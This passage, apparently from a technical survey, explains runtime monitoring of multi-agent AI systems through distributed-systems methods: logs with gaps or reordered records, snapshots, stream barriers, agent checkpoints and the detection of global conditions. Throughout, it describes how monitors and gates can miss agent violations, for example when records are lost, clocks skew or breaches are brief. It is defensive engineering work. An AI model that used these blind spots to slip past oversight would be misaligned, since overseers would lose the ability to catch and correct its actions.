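| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked like a proper sequence. With only the MCP events, the monitor never received approvals and blocked everything. These are very small numbers from scripted runs, so they don't indicate how often such errors would occur in practice. They do show that missing information can cause a monitor either to miss violations or to block legitimate actions.

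Leaving out records that seem irrelevant can also make a monitor misapply a rule. One of Ferrando's other rules requires an approval within the last six steps, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. If someone leaves out diagnostic steps as unnecessary, an approval from ten steps ago may appear to be four steps old and wrongly satisfy the rule.

A gate also has to treat violations differently than an audit does. Under the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request", one blocked attempt permanently sets the verdict to "violated", so a gate that blocks on that verdict would block every later request too. Ferrando's gate checks only whether the current request is acceptable given what has happened so far. After a refusal, the agent can obtain approval and try again, while the audit log keeps the failed attempt.

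Ferrando's study is much smaller than Kekatos and colleagues', but it tests actual blocking and its logs contain approvals. Both studies avoid the difficulty of concurrent agents. Kekatos and colleagues use one agent's log at a time, and Ferrando assumes a central component that delivers all events in a definite order.

### When records may be missing

When the log has gaps, the monitor must allow for different pasts as well as different futures. Let $w$ be the incomplete log and $U_w$ the set of all complete histories that agree with it, so that the unknown future counts as one more gap, at the end of the log. Basin and colleagues call a conclusive verdict *sound* if it is correct for every history in $U_w$.

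Suppose a log is complete from 9:00 to 9:30 except that any record from between 9:10 and 9:15 may be missing.

| Rule | What the log shows | Verdict if nothing is missing | Verdict with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send the customer file outside | Agent emails the file at 9:20 | violated | violated |
| No deletion without prior approval | Deletion at 9:05, no approval | violated | violated |
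| No deletion without prior approval | Deletion at 9:20, no approval | violated | unknown |
| Answer requests within ten minutes | Request at 9:04, no answer | violated | unknown |
| Answer requests within ten minutes | Request at 9:16, no answer | violated | violated |

The email is still a violation because no missing record could undo it. A deletion is a violation only if no approval came before it, and an approval may have been lost in the gap. The deletion at 9:05 is still a violation because the gap begins after it, and an approval at 9:12 would have come too late. Inferring a violation from the absence of a record is therefore sound only if the log is complete for the period when that record would have had to appear.

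A logged approval can also become inconclusive if people can revoke approvals. If someone approves a deletion at 9:02 and the agent deletes the data at 9:20, a revocation between those times may be missing from the log. The same problem arose in the earlier example of agents A and B, where the record of A's revocation had not arrived.

In an audit, "unknown" is a good answer, and it indicates which records to look for. A gate has to turn it into a decision to allow or block the action. Ferrando notes that blocking doubtful actions keeps unsafe ones from getting through but may stop safe ones. It would make sense to block a doubtful deletion, which the agent can carry out later, but to allow a doubtful file read if the file isn't confidential.

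### Which rules survive loss and reordering

Checking every possible gap in a long log separately would be impractical. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, treat unreliable communication as a set of changes to the log, called mutations. A verdict is *trustworthy* if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given mutation, and a rule can likewise be *immune* to a mutation. They prove that being safe against a single mutation is equivalent to being safe against any number of them.

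If removing one record from any log never changes the verdict on a rule, then by induction removing several records doesn't either, because each removal leaves another log. It is therefore enough to check whether losing one record could change the verdict, and a person can often tell by reading the rule.

Loss and reordering affect different rules. In each case in this table, the monitor has reported a violation by treating the records it received as a complete log in the correct order.

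| Rule | Could loss have caused a false accusation? | Could reordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the customer file outside | No | No |
| Never contact an outside address after reading the customer file | No | Yes |
| By the end of the task, have an approval for every deletion, before or after it | Yes | No |
| No deletion without prior approval | Yes | Yes |

Contacting an outside address is harmless if the agent did it before reading the file, so finding a violation depends on the order of those two records. Losing other records doesn't affect the finding. A stricter rule, such as "never do both in the same task", would make the order irrelevant but would also forbid some harmless runs. That rule may be worth using if the log comes from several machines and nobody is sure of its order.

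The table covers only false accusations. A missing record can also hide a violation of any of the four rules, because it may be the record of the forbidden email or the deletion. A log that may have gaps can show that an agent sent the file, but not that it didn't.

### Late and reordered records

A missing record is often just late. Basin and colleagues object that holding back later records until it arrives can delay reporting a violation the monitor could already have detected. Their monitor processes each record as it arrives and tracks where the gaps are.

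The monitor begins with a single gap that covers all of time. When a record arrives with a timestamp, the monitor splits the gap at that point and fills in what the record contains. Each part of the system numbers its own actions in sequence, and the monitor uses these numbers to check whether anything else happened between two records. If records 3 and 4 come from the same part, nothing is missing between them, so the monitor closes the gap.

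In this example, four records from one agent arrive in the wrong order. One rule is "no deletion without prior approval", and the other is "never delete the live database".

| Order of arrival | Record | Gaps before 9:20 | "No deletion without prior approval" | "Never delete the live database" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 1, 9:00: task starts | After 9:00 | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | No. 4, 9:20: agent deletes the live database | 9:00 to 9:20 | unknown | violated |
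| 3 | No. 3, 9:15: agent reads a file | 9:00 to 9:15 | unknown | violated |
| 4 | No. 2, 9:05: agent lists a folder | None | violated | violated |

A monitor that processed records only in order would not have checked the deletion until record 2 arrived. If record 2 had been lost, it would never have reported the violation, despite already having the evidence. Basin and colleagues' monitor reports the violation of "never delete the live database" at once. It reports the missing approval only when no remaining gap could contain one, because an approval in record 2 would have made the deletion comply with the approval rule.

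Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap in the log never overturns a conclusive verdict. They also show that if messages can be late but are never lost, the monitor eventually reports violations and satisfactions, although this is only roughly true because some rules never yield a conclusive verdict. These reports may come much too late for a gate.

Like vector clocks, sequence numbers alone don't show that an agent's last record is missing, as with A's revocation. Basin and colleagues let each component send "alive" messages containing the time and the component's current sequence number. If the last record received from A was number 2 and an alive message arrives with number 3, a record is missing. If the number is still 2, A had done nothing more by that time.

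Besides adding message overhead, the method can report "unknown" even when every way of filling the gaps would give the same result. This happens because the monitor works out its verdict on a rule by combining the verdicts on the rule's parts. For example, "the agent either had approval or did not have it" is true in every possible history, but if the approval record is missing, the monitor marks both halves as unknown and therefore the whole rule as unknown. Basin and colleagues accept this because a monitor that never missed such a case would have to decide whether a rule can be satisfied at all, and no algorithm can do that for every rule in their language.

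Tests of a prototype used artificial bank logs with about 100 events per second over one minute. One rule required the bank to report any transaction above $2,000 within three seconds. Checking a log took under a second when the records were in order and around two seconds when they were heavily out of order. For more complicated rules, the time grew rapidly with disorder, and memory use reached almost 1 GB. MonPoly, which requires ordered records, was up to a thousand times faster. The prototype could handle hundreds of events per second, or several thousand if the rules did not refer to data such as customers and amounts. If 950 agents each take one action every two seconds, they produce 475 events per second, which the prototype could probably handle for simple rules.

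The monitor is assumed to know about every component that could act. This assumption needs care with AI agents, which may start further agents in the middle of a task. Basin and colleagues suggest that a new component register with the monitor and wait for confirmation before becoming active. A platform could enforce this for its own subagents, but not for agents started elsewhere.

The monitor also uses timestamps to order records from different components. Basin and colleagues warn that because clocks are imperfect, the monitor's conclusions may be valid only for the timestamps it received. If A's clock runs a minute fast, an approval that came just before a deletion can appear to come after it, and the monitor will report a violation that never happened. Rules based on causal order instead of log order avoid this dependence on clocks.

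### Eight rules on the Internet Computer

In practice, much of the difficulty is getting the right records. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues applied MonPoly to a public platform that runs applications on over 1,200 machines around the world. The platform produces about 1,500 log entries per second, or more than 400 GB a day. Monitoring researchers and the platform's developers collaborated on the project, which produced eight formal rules.

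All eight policies could be checked on logs from the developers' tests, but only four could be checked on the live system, because the others needed detailed log entries that the developers leave out there to reduce the load. In a simulation with three hours of live logs, MonPoly kept up with two of the four, one that flags serious error messages and one that flags data centres where machines restart too often.

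The two rules that the monitor couldn't keep up with required more comparison between machines. One checks whether a machine logs entries at a different rate from the other machines, which can reveal a fault before it causes a failure. The monitor began to fall behind on this rule after about 13 minutes, and the researchers stopped the run when the delay reached ten minutes. With the other rule, about unauthorised connections, the delay reached ten minutes immediately. These delays would have kept growing because records arrived faster than the monitor could process them.

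The comparison of logging rates would be harder to apply to AI agents. The machines in a group on the Internet Computer all carry out the same operations, so one that logs much less than the others stands out. In a team of agents with different tasks, an agent may log less than the others because it is thinking.

Each group of machines adds blocks of transactions to a shared record, on average about one per second. The requirement that the record keep growing has no natural time limit, so the researchers set a deadline of 80 seconds between blocks. They describe this as conservative, and a stall of 79 seconds goes unreported. Even so, they had to ignore violations while machines were joining or leaving a group, because a machine that is catching up can be legitimately slow.

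Another requirement was that a machine whose copy of the shared data differs from the others must eventually recover. To check this, the researchers added a final event to each test log and looked for machines that had still not recovered by then. This method doesn't work on the live system because it never ends.

The rules also tolerate some outdated information. A machine should accept connections only from its own group, but a machine that has just changed groups may not have registered the change yet. The rule therefore excuses a failed connection attempt if the two machines were in the same group within the last 15 minutes. A similar allowance could suit agents that briefly keep using a permission after losing it, if the actions are harmless enough.

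In most cases the existing logs didn't contain enough information to check the rules the researchers first had in mind. The developers sometimes added what was missing, but the researchers dropped several rules because they couldn't get the necessary entries. The researchers found more kinds of real bugs while drafting the rules than while running the final versions.

Keeping the rules working was a separate problem. Developers assumed that only people read the logs, so they changed the wording of messages freely, which broke the monitoring software. Tests could catch a changed format. But moving a logging statement to another place in the program can change what the message means without changing how it looks, and the researchers had no way to detect that.

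## The Chandy–Lamport snapshot of a running system

A log shows what each agent did, but some questions are about the whole team's state, such as whether every agent has finished or whether two are waiting for each other. LangGraph can record such a state because its nodes wait for one another between rounds. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) showed how to record a consistent state while the processes keep working.

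### One permit, counted wrongly

Chandy and Lamport's first example is a single token that two processes pass back and forth. In this section, the token is a permit to deploy changes to a live website, and the processes are agents A and B. Exactly one permit exists, and it is always in one of four places: with A, on its way to B, with B, or on its way back to A.

A monitor that queries the agents one at a time can get the count wrong. In both rows of this table, A starts with the permit and then sends it to B.

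| First question | Meanwhile | Second question | Permits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the permit | The permit travels to B | B has the permit | 2 |
| B has no permit | A sends the permit | A has no permit | 0 |

The first pair of answers is an inconsistent cut, because B has received a permit that A has not yet sent. The second pair is consistent, but the monitor misses the permit in transit.

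Inspecting the queue between the agents as well helps only if the monitor does so at the right time. If it checks A before A sends the permit and the queue afterwards, it counts the permit twice. If it checks the queue before A sends the permit and checks A afterwards, it misses the permit.

Let $n$ be the number of messages that A had sent to B when the monitor recorded A's state, and $n'$ the number A had sent when the monitor recorded the queue. In the double count $n = 0$ and $n' = 1$, and in the miss it is the other way round. A consistent state needs $n = n'$. By the same reasoning, the records of B and of the queue must agree on the number $m$ of messages that B had received. No channel delivers more messages than it was given, so

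$$n \ge m,$$

and the recorded queue has to contain exactly the messages from number $m+1$ to number $n$. The monitor can't inspect A, B and the queue at the same instant, so it needs some other way to establish where message $n$ ended.

### The marker rules

Chandy and Lamport's solution is a *marker*, a message that has no effect on the agents' work. It separates the messages an agent sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards. Any agent can start a snapshot by recording its own state. The agents then follow two rules.

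1. **Sending.** After recording its state, an agent sends a marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. **Receiving.** If a marker arrives at an agent that has not recorded its state, the agent records it at once, and records the marker's channel as empty. If the agent has already recorded its state, it records the channel as the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

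In this run, B starts a snapshot just after A has sent the permit.

| Step | What happens | What goes into the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends the permit to B | |
| 2 | B starts the snapshot and sends a marker to A | B: no permit |
| 3 | The permit arrives at B | (B notes it for the channel from A) |
| 4 | B's marker arrives at A, and A sends a marker to B | A: no permit. Channel from B to A: empty |
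| 5 | A's marker arrives at B | Channel from A to B: the permit |

The snapshot contains one permit, in transit to B. By step 5, B has had the permit for some time and may already have used it to deploy something, because the agents keep working while the snapshot is taken.

If A starts the snapshot while it still has the permit, it records that it has the permit, sends the marker, and only then sends the permit. The marker arrives first, so B records that it has no permit and that the channel is empty. The snapshot again contains one permit, this time held by A.

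Each agent now has its own piece of the snapshot and still has to send it to the monitor. As with vector clocks, the platform's software should do this work, not the language model.

### What the method assumes

Channels must deliver messages in the order agents sent them, or both of the original errors come back. If the permit could overtake the marker in the last example, A and B would both record having the permit. If A had sent the permit before the marker and the marker overtook it, neither agent would record having the permit and the channel would appear empty. On a messaging service that doesn't keep order, the software could number the messages and hold back any that arrive early.

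Channels must also be reliable, and agents must not crash. If B's marker to A is lost, or B crashes before sending it, A never finishes recording the channel from B. Delays are finite but can be arbitrarily long, so A can't tell whether to keep waiting.

The markers must also be able to reach every process. If A sends messages to B but B never sends any to A, a snapshot that B starts will not reach A. Chandy and Lamport allow several processes to start the same snapshot, so A can record its state without waiting for a marker.

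The assumption most likely to fail for AI agents is that every channel carries markers. If A writes the permit to a shared file and B reads it there, B can have the permit before any marker reaches B, and the snapshot may contain two permits. To prevent this, the file store has to take part in the algorithm as a process, recording its contents and passing on markers.

A snapshot requires one marker per channel. If every agent can write to every other, that means 240 markers for 16 agents and 901,550 for 950. A central exchange that takes part in the snapshot, with one channel to and one from each agent, would reduce the number for 950 agents to 1,900.

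### A state that may never have occurred

Chandy and Lamport's second example produces a snapshot of a state the system was never in. Adapted to agents, the example starts with A and B both idle. A begins a snapshot, records that it is idle, and sends a marker to B. A then starts some tests and tells B. Next, before A's marker arrives, B starts a build and tells A. When the marker arrives, B records that it is building, so the snapshot shows A idle and B building.

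In the snapshot, B is working and A is idle, with B's message on its way to A. But the team actually went from neither agent working, to only A working, to both working, so B was never the only one working.

A theorem in the paper shows why such a snapshot is still useful. Let $S_{\text{start}}$ be the real state when the first agent records itself, $S_{\text{end}}$ the real state when the last recording is complete, and $S^*$ the state in the snapshot. Then the system could have gone from $S_{\text{start}}$ to $S^*$ and on to $S_{\text{end}}$ through the same events in a different order. In the example, B could have started its build before A started the tests.

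The proof reorders the events. An event is *early* if it happened before its agent recorded its state, and *late* if it happened after. A starting its tests is late, and B starting its build is early. Whenever a late event comes directly before an early one, the two belong to different agents, because an agent's early events all precede its late ones. The late event also can't be the sending of a message whose receipt is the early event. The sender would have sent a marker ahead of that message, so the receiver would have recorded its state before receiving it, which would make the receipt late. Neither event depends on the other, so they can be swapped without changing the state after both.

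Repeated swaps produce an order in which every early event precedes every late one. The state between the two groups is the snapshot.

Two snapshots of the same run may not fit into one sequence. If B had begun a second snapshot just before starting its build, and its marker had reached A after the tests started, that snapshot would have shown only A working. *Complete CALM* (2026) points out that neither of two such cuts need contain the other. A monitor that compares them could conclude that B stopped working and A took over, when both started and neither stopped.

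### What a snapshot can prove

A *stable property* stays true once it has become true. If $y$ is one, it carries over from each of the three states to the next:

$$y(S_{\text{start}}) \Rightarrow y(S^*) \Rightarrow y(S_{\text{end}}).$$

So if a snapshot that runs from 9:00 to 9:02 contains a deadlock, the agents are deadlocked at 9:02, and they still will be when someone reads the alert at 9:05. If they were already deadlocked at 9:00, the snapshot will contain that deadlock. If the snapshot contains no deadlock, the agents weren't deadlocked at 9:00, but they may be by 9:02. If a two-minute snapshot starts every five minutes, the monitor finds any deadlock within seven minutes of when it forms, plus the time it takes to collect the pieces of the snapshot.

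Whether a property is stable depends on what the agents and their operators can do. A deadlock is stable if every agent waits indefinitely, but not if agents give up after ten minutes. In that case, the alert at 9:05 may describe a deadlock that has already ended. Chandy and Lamport acknowledge that deadlock is not strictly stable when something can break it. They suggest dividing the run into numbered phases, because a statement like "phase 7 has ended" stays true once it becomes true.

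The same approach works for a finished task. "Every agent is idle and no message is in transit" stops being true when the user asks for a change, but "the agents have finished the user's first request" stays true. "The permit is lost" is also stable, as long as nobody can issue a replacement.

A momentary double permit is not a stable property. Suppose a fault leaves A with a copy of the permit for two seconds after B receives it, and both agents deploy. If the snapshot records A's state before A sent the permit, or after the copy disappeared, it contains a single permit. Taking snapshots more often makes catching the fault more likely but does not guarantee it.

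A snapshot that contains two permits shows that the system has a fault, because no reachable state of a correct system has two. But the two permits need not have existed at the same time. Perhaps A discarded an expired permit, and another agent then issued a new one without waiting for word from A. The order happened to be safe in this run, so the overlap is a possible violation rather than a definite one.

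Developers can make some violations stable. If the platform sets a flag when an agent emails the customer file outside, and nobody can clear the flag, every later snapshot will contain it. This works when one agent's own record is enough to show the violation, but not for the double permit, because neither A nor B can tell from its own record that the other also has a permit.

### When asking twice is enough

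A monitor can detect some stable properties without markers. *Using Consistent Subcuts for Detecting Stable Properties* (Marzullo and Sabel, 1992) identified a class of these called *locally stable*. *Efficient detection of a locally stable predicate in a distributed system* (Atreya, Mittal and colleagues, 2007) uses the simplest version of the definition, in which a property is locally stable if the data it depends on also stop changing once it holds. When A and B are deadlocked, for example, the deadlock persists and each keeps waiting for the other.

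Asking each agent once can still produce a false alarm. Suppose A needs a file that B is using and tells the monitor that it is waiting for B. B then releases the file, and A continues. Later B needs something from A and tells the monitor that it is waiting for A. The monitor reports a deadlock, although A and B were never waiting for each other at the same time.

To fix this, Atreya and colleagues have the monitor poll every agent again, starting only after the first round of answers is complete. Each agent's software sets a flag whenever the relevant data change and clears it after each answer. In the second round, A's flag shows that its data have changed since its first answer, so the monitor rejects the alarm and keeps polling.

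If no flag is set in the second round, the answers can be trusted. Nothing relevant changed between each agent's two answers, so the agents' answers together describe the system at a moment between the rounds, when every agent had answered once and none had answered again. A marker snapshot, by contrast, may record a state that never occurred.

Comparing the answers wouldn't be a safe substitute for the flag, because an agent could answer "idle" in the first round, receive a message, work for a minute and answer "idle" again in the second. It might have sent work to another agent in between.

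To check that a task is finished, the monitor also needs to know that no messages are in transit. Agents can report how many messages they have sent and received on each channel, and a channel is empty if its two counts match. Counting messages works even on channels that deliver them out of order, and it leaves the messages unchanged. Marzullo and Sabel's own method attached a form of vector clock to the messages.

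Not every stable property is locally stable. Marzullo and Sabel consider a system that can lose tokens but not create them, so "there are no more than two tokens" stays true once it is true. The property is still not locally stable, because the remaining tokens keep moving and the agents' data keep changing, and a monitor that waited for a quiet interval might wait forever.

| Property | Stable? | Locally stable? | What finds it |
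|---|---|---|---|
| A and B wait for each other, and neither gives up | Yes | Yes | Two rounds of questions, or a snapshot |
| All agents have finished the task, with no messages in transit | Yes | Yes | Two rounds of questions, or a snapshot |
| The permit is lost, and nobody can issue another | Yes | Yes | Two rounds of questions, or a snapshot |
| No more than two permits are left, and nobody can issue more | Yes | No | A snapshot |
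| Two agents briefly hold the same permit | No | No | Neither method reliably |

Once a locally stable property holds, two complete rounds are enough to detect it. If the questions and answers travel along a tree of agents, a round among 16 agents takes 30 messages. Two rounds take 60, compared with 240 markers for a snapshot when every pair of agents has channels in both directions. A monitor that polls continually can send far more messages than that before anything happens, so Atreya and colleagues describe a version that polls only after an agent has reported an event.

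### Barriers in stream processing

Many systems use Chandy and Lamport's idea to recover from failures. Apache Flink, for example, is open-source software for processing data that arrive continuously, such as card payments. The data flow through a graph of *operators*, which may keep state, such as a running total for each customer. If a machine fails, Flink restores the latest complete snapshot and replays the data that came in after it.

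Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (2015) adapted the markers to such graphs in *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, aiming to avoid both stopping the whole system and saving every record in transit. They called these markers *barriers*, but unlike the barrier between LangGraph's rounds, the markers travel with the data and don't make every process stop at once.

A coordinator periodically inserts a barrier into each source of data. If an operator with two inputs receives the barrier on one first, it buffers new messages from that input and keeps processing the other until the barrier arrives there too. By then it has processed every message ahead of the barriers and none behind them. It records its state, sends barriers onwards and resumes reading both inputs.

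Because the operator has processed everything ahead of the barriers, the snapshot doesn't need to include messages in transit. It contains only the operators' states and the position reached in each source. However, the faster input has to wait for the slower one. According to Apache Flink's *Stateful Stream Processing*, this wait usually adds a few milliseconds, but it can last hours if data move slowly along some path.

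Loops need different treatment. If one agent writes code and another sends it back for revision, the writer can't wait for a barrier from the reviewer, because the reviewer is waiting for a barrier from the writer. In Carbone and colleagues' algorithm, the writer records its state and sends its barrier on without waiting for the reviewer's. The writer then logs whatever the reviewer sends until the barrier returns, and the log becomes part of the snapshot. This is Chandy and Lamport's second rule, applied only to the channel that closes the loop.

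Since version 1.11, Flink has also offered *unaligned* checkpoints, in which barriers jump ahead of queued data and the snapshot includes the data they overtook. This brings Flink closer to the original algorithm and suits slow operators better. But Apache Flink's *Checkpointing under backpressure* warns that Flink can't interrupt an operator in the middle of a record, so even an unaligned barrier has to wait until the operator finishes that record.

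With AI agents this wait could be long. A reviewing agent might take ten minutes per code change, and have just started on one with five more in its queue. If Flink handles each review as one record, an ordinary barrier at the back of the queue waits an hour, while an unaligned barrier waits ten minutes. Ten minutes may be acceptable for detecting a deadlock, but a gate can't hold up every deployment that long.

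### Agents inside a stream

Flink Agents, a subproject of Flink, turns an agent into an operator in such a graph. It is designed for agents that respond to events, such as a failed payment or a sensor reading, without a person prompting them. *Apache Flink Agents 0.3.0 Release Announcement* (Xie, 2026) describes that version as still a preview.

Flink can safely recalculate a total after a failure, because the restored state doesn't include the first calculation. But a restored agent may email a customer twice, as a restarted LangGraph node can. Xuannan (2025), in *Add Consistency Guarantee section in deployment documentation*, therefore distinguishes two guarantees. Flink's snapshots ensure that each event affects the agents' state and output exactly once. To ensure that each *action* happens exactly once, developers must also set up a separate store where Flink Agents records completed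 actions.

Even then, the result depends on how far the email had got when the system failed.

| When the failure happened | What happens to the email on recovery |
|---|---|
| The action was complete, but there was no action store | The agent may send it again |
| The action was complete, and the store had recorded it | The agent doesn't send it again |
| The action was incomplete, but the store had the result of the email call | The agent reuses the result, if the developer marked the call as durable |
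| The email call had started, but the store had no result | The agent sends it again, unless the developer has provided a way to check |

*Apache Flink Agents 0.2.0 Release Announcement* (Song, 2026) presents the feature in the third row as a way to avoid duplicate payments and emails. In a comment on the draft documentation, xintongsong wrote more cautiously that it avoids repeated calls "with best efforts, rather than strict guarantees". The code around the saved calls always runs again.

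The fourth row is the hardest case, because the email service may or may not have received the request. Another comment by xintongsong explains that the framework can't determine by itself whether to repeat such a call. Version 0.3.0 lets developers supply a *reconciler*, a function that runs during recovery and determines how to handle the call. For a payment, it could check with the bank whether the transfer went through.

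The guarantee about actions also requires the inputs for each key (such as a customer number) to arrive in the same order after recovery as before. If two messages from one customer swap places, Flink Agents falls back to the weaker guarantee, and actions may happen twice. A language model that gets the same question again may also choose a different tool, and then the saved result of the original call is of no use. Saving the model's answers as well as the tools' results reduces this risk.

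### What an agent's recorded state must contain

Chandy and Lamport treat a process's state as a single thing that the process can record in one step. An AI agent's state is spread over several places. *Planarian* (2026) counts files, running processes and the state of external services as parts of an agent's environment. The agent's state also includes the model's context, which is the text it works from. A monitor that counts permits needs only the permits that agents hold and those in transit, but checking other properties requires more of the state.

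| Part of the state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Context, including earlier tool results | The monitor can't tell whether B had read about the revocation |
| Queued messages | A task appears finished although a message is about to restart it |
| Tool calls in flight | Every agent appears idle while a deployment is still running |
| Files and running processes | A restored agent relies on a test server that no longer exists |

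The parts also have to match. If the software saves an agent's files at 9:00 and its context at 9:01, the context may describe an edit that the saved files lack. The record of that single agent is then already an inconsistent cut. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) raises a related objection to Chandy and Lamport's algorithm. Each process must record its state atomically, as if in a single instant, and a database copy could not commit transactions while recording its state. An agent would likewise have to pause its writes or use storage that can preserve an earlier version while writes continue.

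Tool calls in flight are hard to capture because the service at the other end often doesn't handle markers. A call to a deployment server and its reply are both messages, so the marker rules would cover them if the server took part in the snapshot. Because it doesn't, a snapshot can show that B has sent the command and has not received a reply, but not whether the website has changed.

One solution is to record an agent only between actions. *TenonAgent* (2026) requires that the current action and every process it started have ended, and that the outcome has been recorded. Later actions also must not depend on anything still running, such as a background server. If an agent doesn't meet these conditions, the system keeps it in memory rather than trying to save and rebuild it. This gives a clean state, but a snapshot of the whole team then has to wait for the slowest tool call.

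Checkpoints in *Agent libOS* (2026) include messages and the model's pending actions, but leave out certain active tasks and the state of outside providers. A monitor that used such a checkpoint to decide whether a team had finished would have to check the missing tasks separately.

Restoring the snapshot can also restore permissions that someone has since revoked. If it dates from just before A revoked its approval, an agent restored from it would still have that approval and could deploy the faulty change. When *Agent libOS* starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it checks the saved permissions against the current ones and removes any that have since been revoked. It also discards pending model actions, which the agent may have chosen while it still had those permissions.

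## Two agents in a forbidden combination of states

Snapshots are good at finding deadlocks because a deadlock lasts, but a team can break some rules for a few seconds and then comply again. Suppose agents A and B rent servers for the same project, and together they may not commit more than $100. A commits $60 and later cancels part of its order, leaving $20 committed. B commits $50, so neither agent exceeds the limit alone.

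Whether they exceeded it together depends on the order of three events.

| Order of events | Total after each event | Above $100? |
|---|---|---|
| A commits, A cancels, B commits | $60, $20, $70 | No |
| A commits, B commits, A cancels | $60, $110, $70 | Yes |
| B commits, A commits, A cancels | $50, $110, $70 | Yes |

If A and B exchange no messages, the records are consistent with all three orders. A monitor that adds up the commitments as updates arrive follows one of these orders, which may not be the real one. Marzullo and Neiger (1991), in *Detection of Global State Predicates*, describe this problem in Meta, a toolkit for managing distributed applications. They had first sent every update to all the controlling processes in one shared order that respected causality. The controllers then always agreed, but they could all miss a momentary overlap.

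### Possibly and definitely

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) replaced the question of whether a condition held with two questions that a monitor can answer from the records. Here the condition is "the total is above $100".

- The condition *possibly* held if at least one order of events that agrees with the records passes through a state where it is true.
- The condition *definitely* held if every order that agrees with the records passes through such a state.

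For the three events above, a breach is possible but not definite. Now suppose that B commits only after hearing of A's $60, and A cancels only after hearing of B's $50. Including messages, there are now seven events: A commits, A tells B, B receives the message, B commits, B tells A, A receives the message, and A cancels. Each happened before the next, so they can have occurred in only one order, and in that order the total reaches $110. The breach is therefore definite, even though the monitor used no clock times.

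To answer such questions in general, Cooper and Marzullo's monitor sorts the consistent cuts into levels by the number of events they contain. The system can move from one cut to any consistent cut that adds a single event to it, so every possible run is a path from level to level. The cuts form a *lattice*, which means that the intersection and union of any two consistent cuts are also consistent.

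The next table shows the lattice for the version without messages. Each entry gives A's commitment plus B's.

| Level | Consistent cuts | Cuts that the "definitely" search keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 60 + 0, 0 + 50 | 60 + 0, 0 + 50 |
| 2 | 20 + 0, 60 + 50 | 20 + 0 |
| 3 | 20 + 50 | 20 + 50 |

To check whether a breach is possible, the monitor searches the levels until it finds a state above $100, which it does at level 2. To check whether a breach is definite, it removes every state above $100 from each level and builds the next level from the rest. If a level is empty after this, every run must have included a breach. Here 20 + 50 remains at the last level because the team could have reached it through 20 + 0, so the breach is not definite.

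When the messages are included, A has five possible points in its history and B has four, which makes 20 cuts. Only eight are consistent, one on each level. The only consistent state at level 4 is 60 + 50, so removing it leaves no state at that level and the breach is definite.

A condition can be definite even when no particular state is. Suppose A and B each switched from an old version of a tool to a new one without exchanging messages. If no two events happen at the same instant, as Marzullo and Neiger assume in their basic definitions, one agent must have switched before the other. The monitor can therefore be sure that the team was running mixed versions at some point, without knowing which agent had the new one.

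"Definitely above $100" and "definitely within $100" can also both be true, since they may refer to different moments. The rule "never above $100" is therefore violated if a breach is definite, and has held so far only if a breach is impossible. If a breach is possible but not definite, the verdict is "unknown".

Cooper and Marzullo treat a possible error as almost certain evidence of a bug, and the two permits in one snapshot are similar evidence. But a possible breach would be a poor basis for accusing someone of overspending.

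Either answer may come late. The monitor can't complete a level until it has enough records from every agent, and B may take ten minutes to produce its next event. Marzullo and Neiger note that without clocks or a limit on message delays, the time between a breach and its detection has no upper bound. The monitor can report a possible breach as soon as it finds one possible state with the forbidden combination, but to report a definite breach it has to rule out every possible order of events that avoids it.

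### Catching a breach while it lasts

Cooper and Marzullo's third term, *currently*, means that the condition is true when the monitor reports it. To achieve this, the monitor has to delay some of the agents' steps:

1. An agent whose next step could only bring a breach closer goes ahead and reports its new commitment.
2. An agent whose next step could end a breach notifies the monitor and waits.
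3. The monitor queries all the other agents, whose software replies at once. Channels keep messages in order, so each reply arrives after that agent's earlier reports.
4. If the reported commitments add up to more than $100, the monitor reports a current breach. If they don't, it lets the waiting agent continue.

In the example, A and B both commit without waiting, but A has to wait before it cancels. B's report of $50 reaches the monitor before B's reply, so the monitor finds the total of $110 while A's $60 is still committed. Detecting this takes very little computation because the monitor doesn't build a lattice.

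But the monitor delays the step that would repair a breach, and this delay can even cause one. Suppose A asks to cancel at 10.0 seconds and B commits at 10.5 seconds, before the monitor's query reaches B. Without the monitor, A would have been down to $20 before B committed. Cooper and Marzullo acknowledge that blocking can make the condition more or less likely to occur.

Preventing a breach requires a gate at the other end, before the step that could begin it.

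| Step | Monitor for "currently" | Gate that prevents a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A commits $60 | Goes ahead | Waits for permission, which the gate grants |
| B commits $50 | Goes ahead | Waits until A is down to $20 |
| A cancels $40 | Waits for the monitor | Goes ahead |

The gate adds each new commitment to its tally before allowing it, and subtracts a cancelled commitment only after the cancellation has taken effect. Its tally is therefore never below the real total, so late records can only make the gate stricter than necessary.

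Agents could avoid the gate by splitting the limit in advance, say $60 for A and $40 for B. Each agent's own software can then enforce its share without any messages. But B's software would refuse B's $50 even if A had spent nothing.

### How many combined states there are

An agent with 100 events passes through 101 states. Three such agents have up to 101³ combined states, about a million, and ten have up to 101¹⁰, about 10²⁰. A monitor that checked a million states per second would take about 3.5 million years to check that many for ten agents. The number of combined states reaches these maximums only if the agents never communicate, because each message rules out some combinations.

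In Marzullo and Neiger's method, agents reduce the number of combinations by reporting an event only if it might change the condition or tells them that another agent may have changed it. If each of ten agents changes its commitment five times, there are at most 6¹⁰ combinations of commitments, or about 60 million. That is manageable for an audit, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

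For conditions in general, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Solving Computation Slicing Using Predicate Detection*, Mittal, Sen and Garg cite their earlier proof that deciding whether a condition possibly held is *NP-complete*. Checking whether the condition holds in one proposed state is easy, but an algorithm that always quickly found a state where it holds would also solve many well-known problems quickly, and no fast method is known for any of them.

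The proof covers even simple-looking conditions, such as "agent 1 or agent 2 is editing, and agent 3 or agent 4 is editing", and so on for many pairs. If the monitor picks one agent from each pair, it can quickly check whether those agents could all have been editing at once. But there are 1,024 ways to pick with 20 agents, and about 10¹⁵ with 100.

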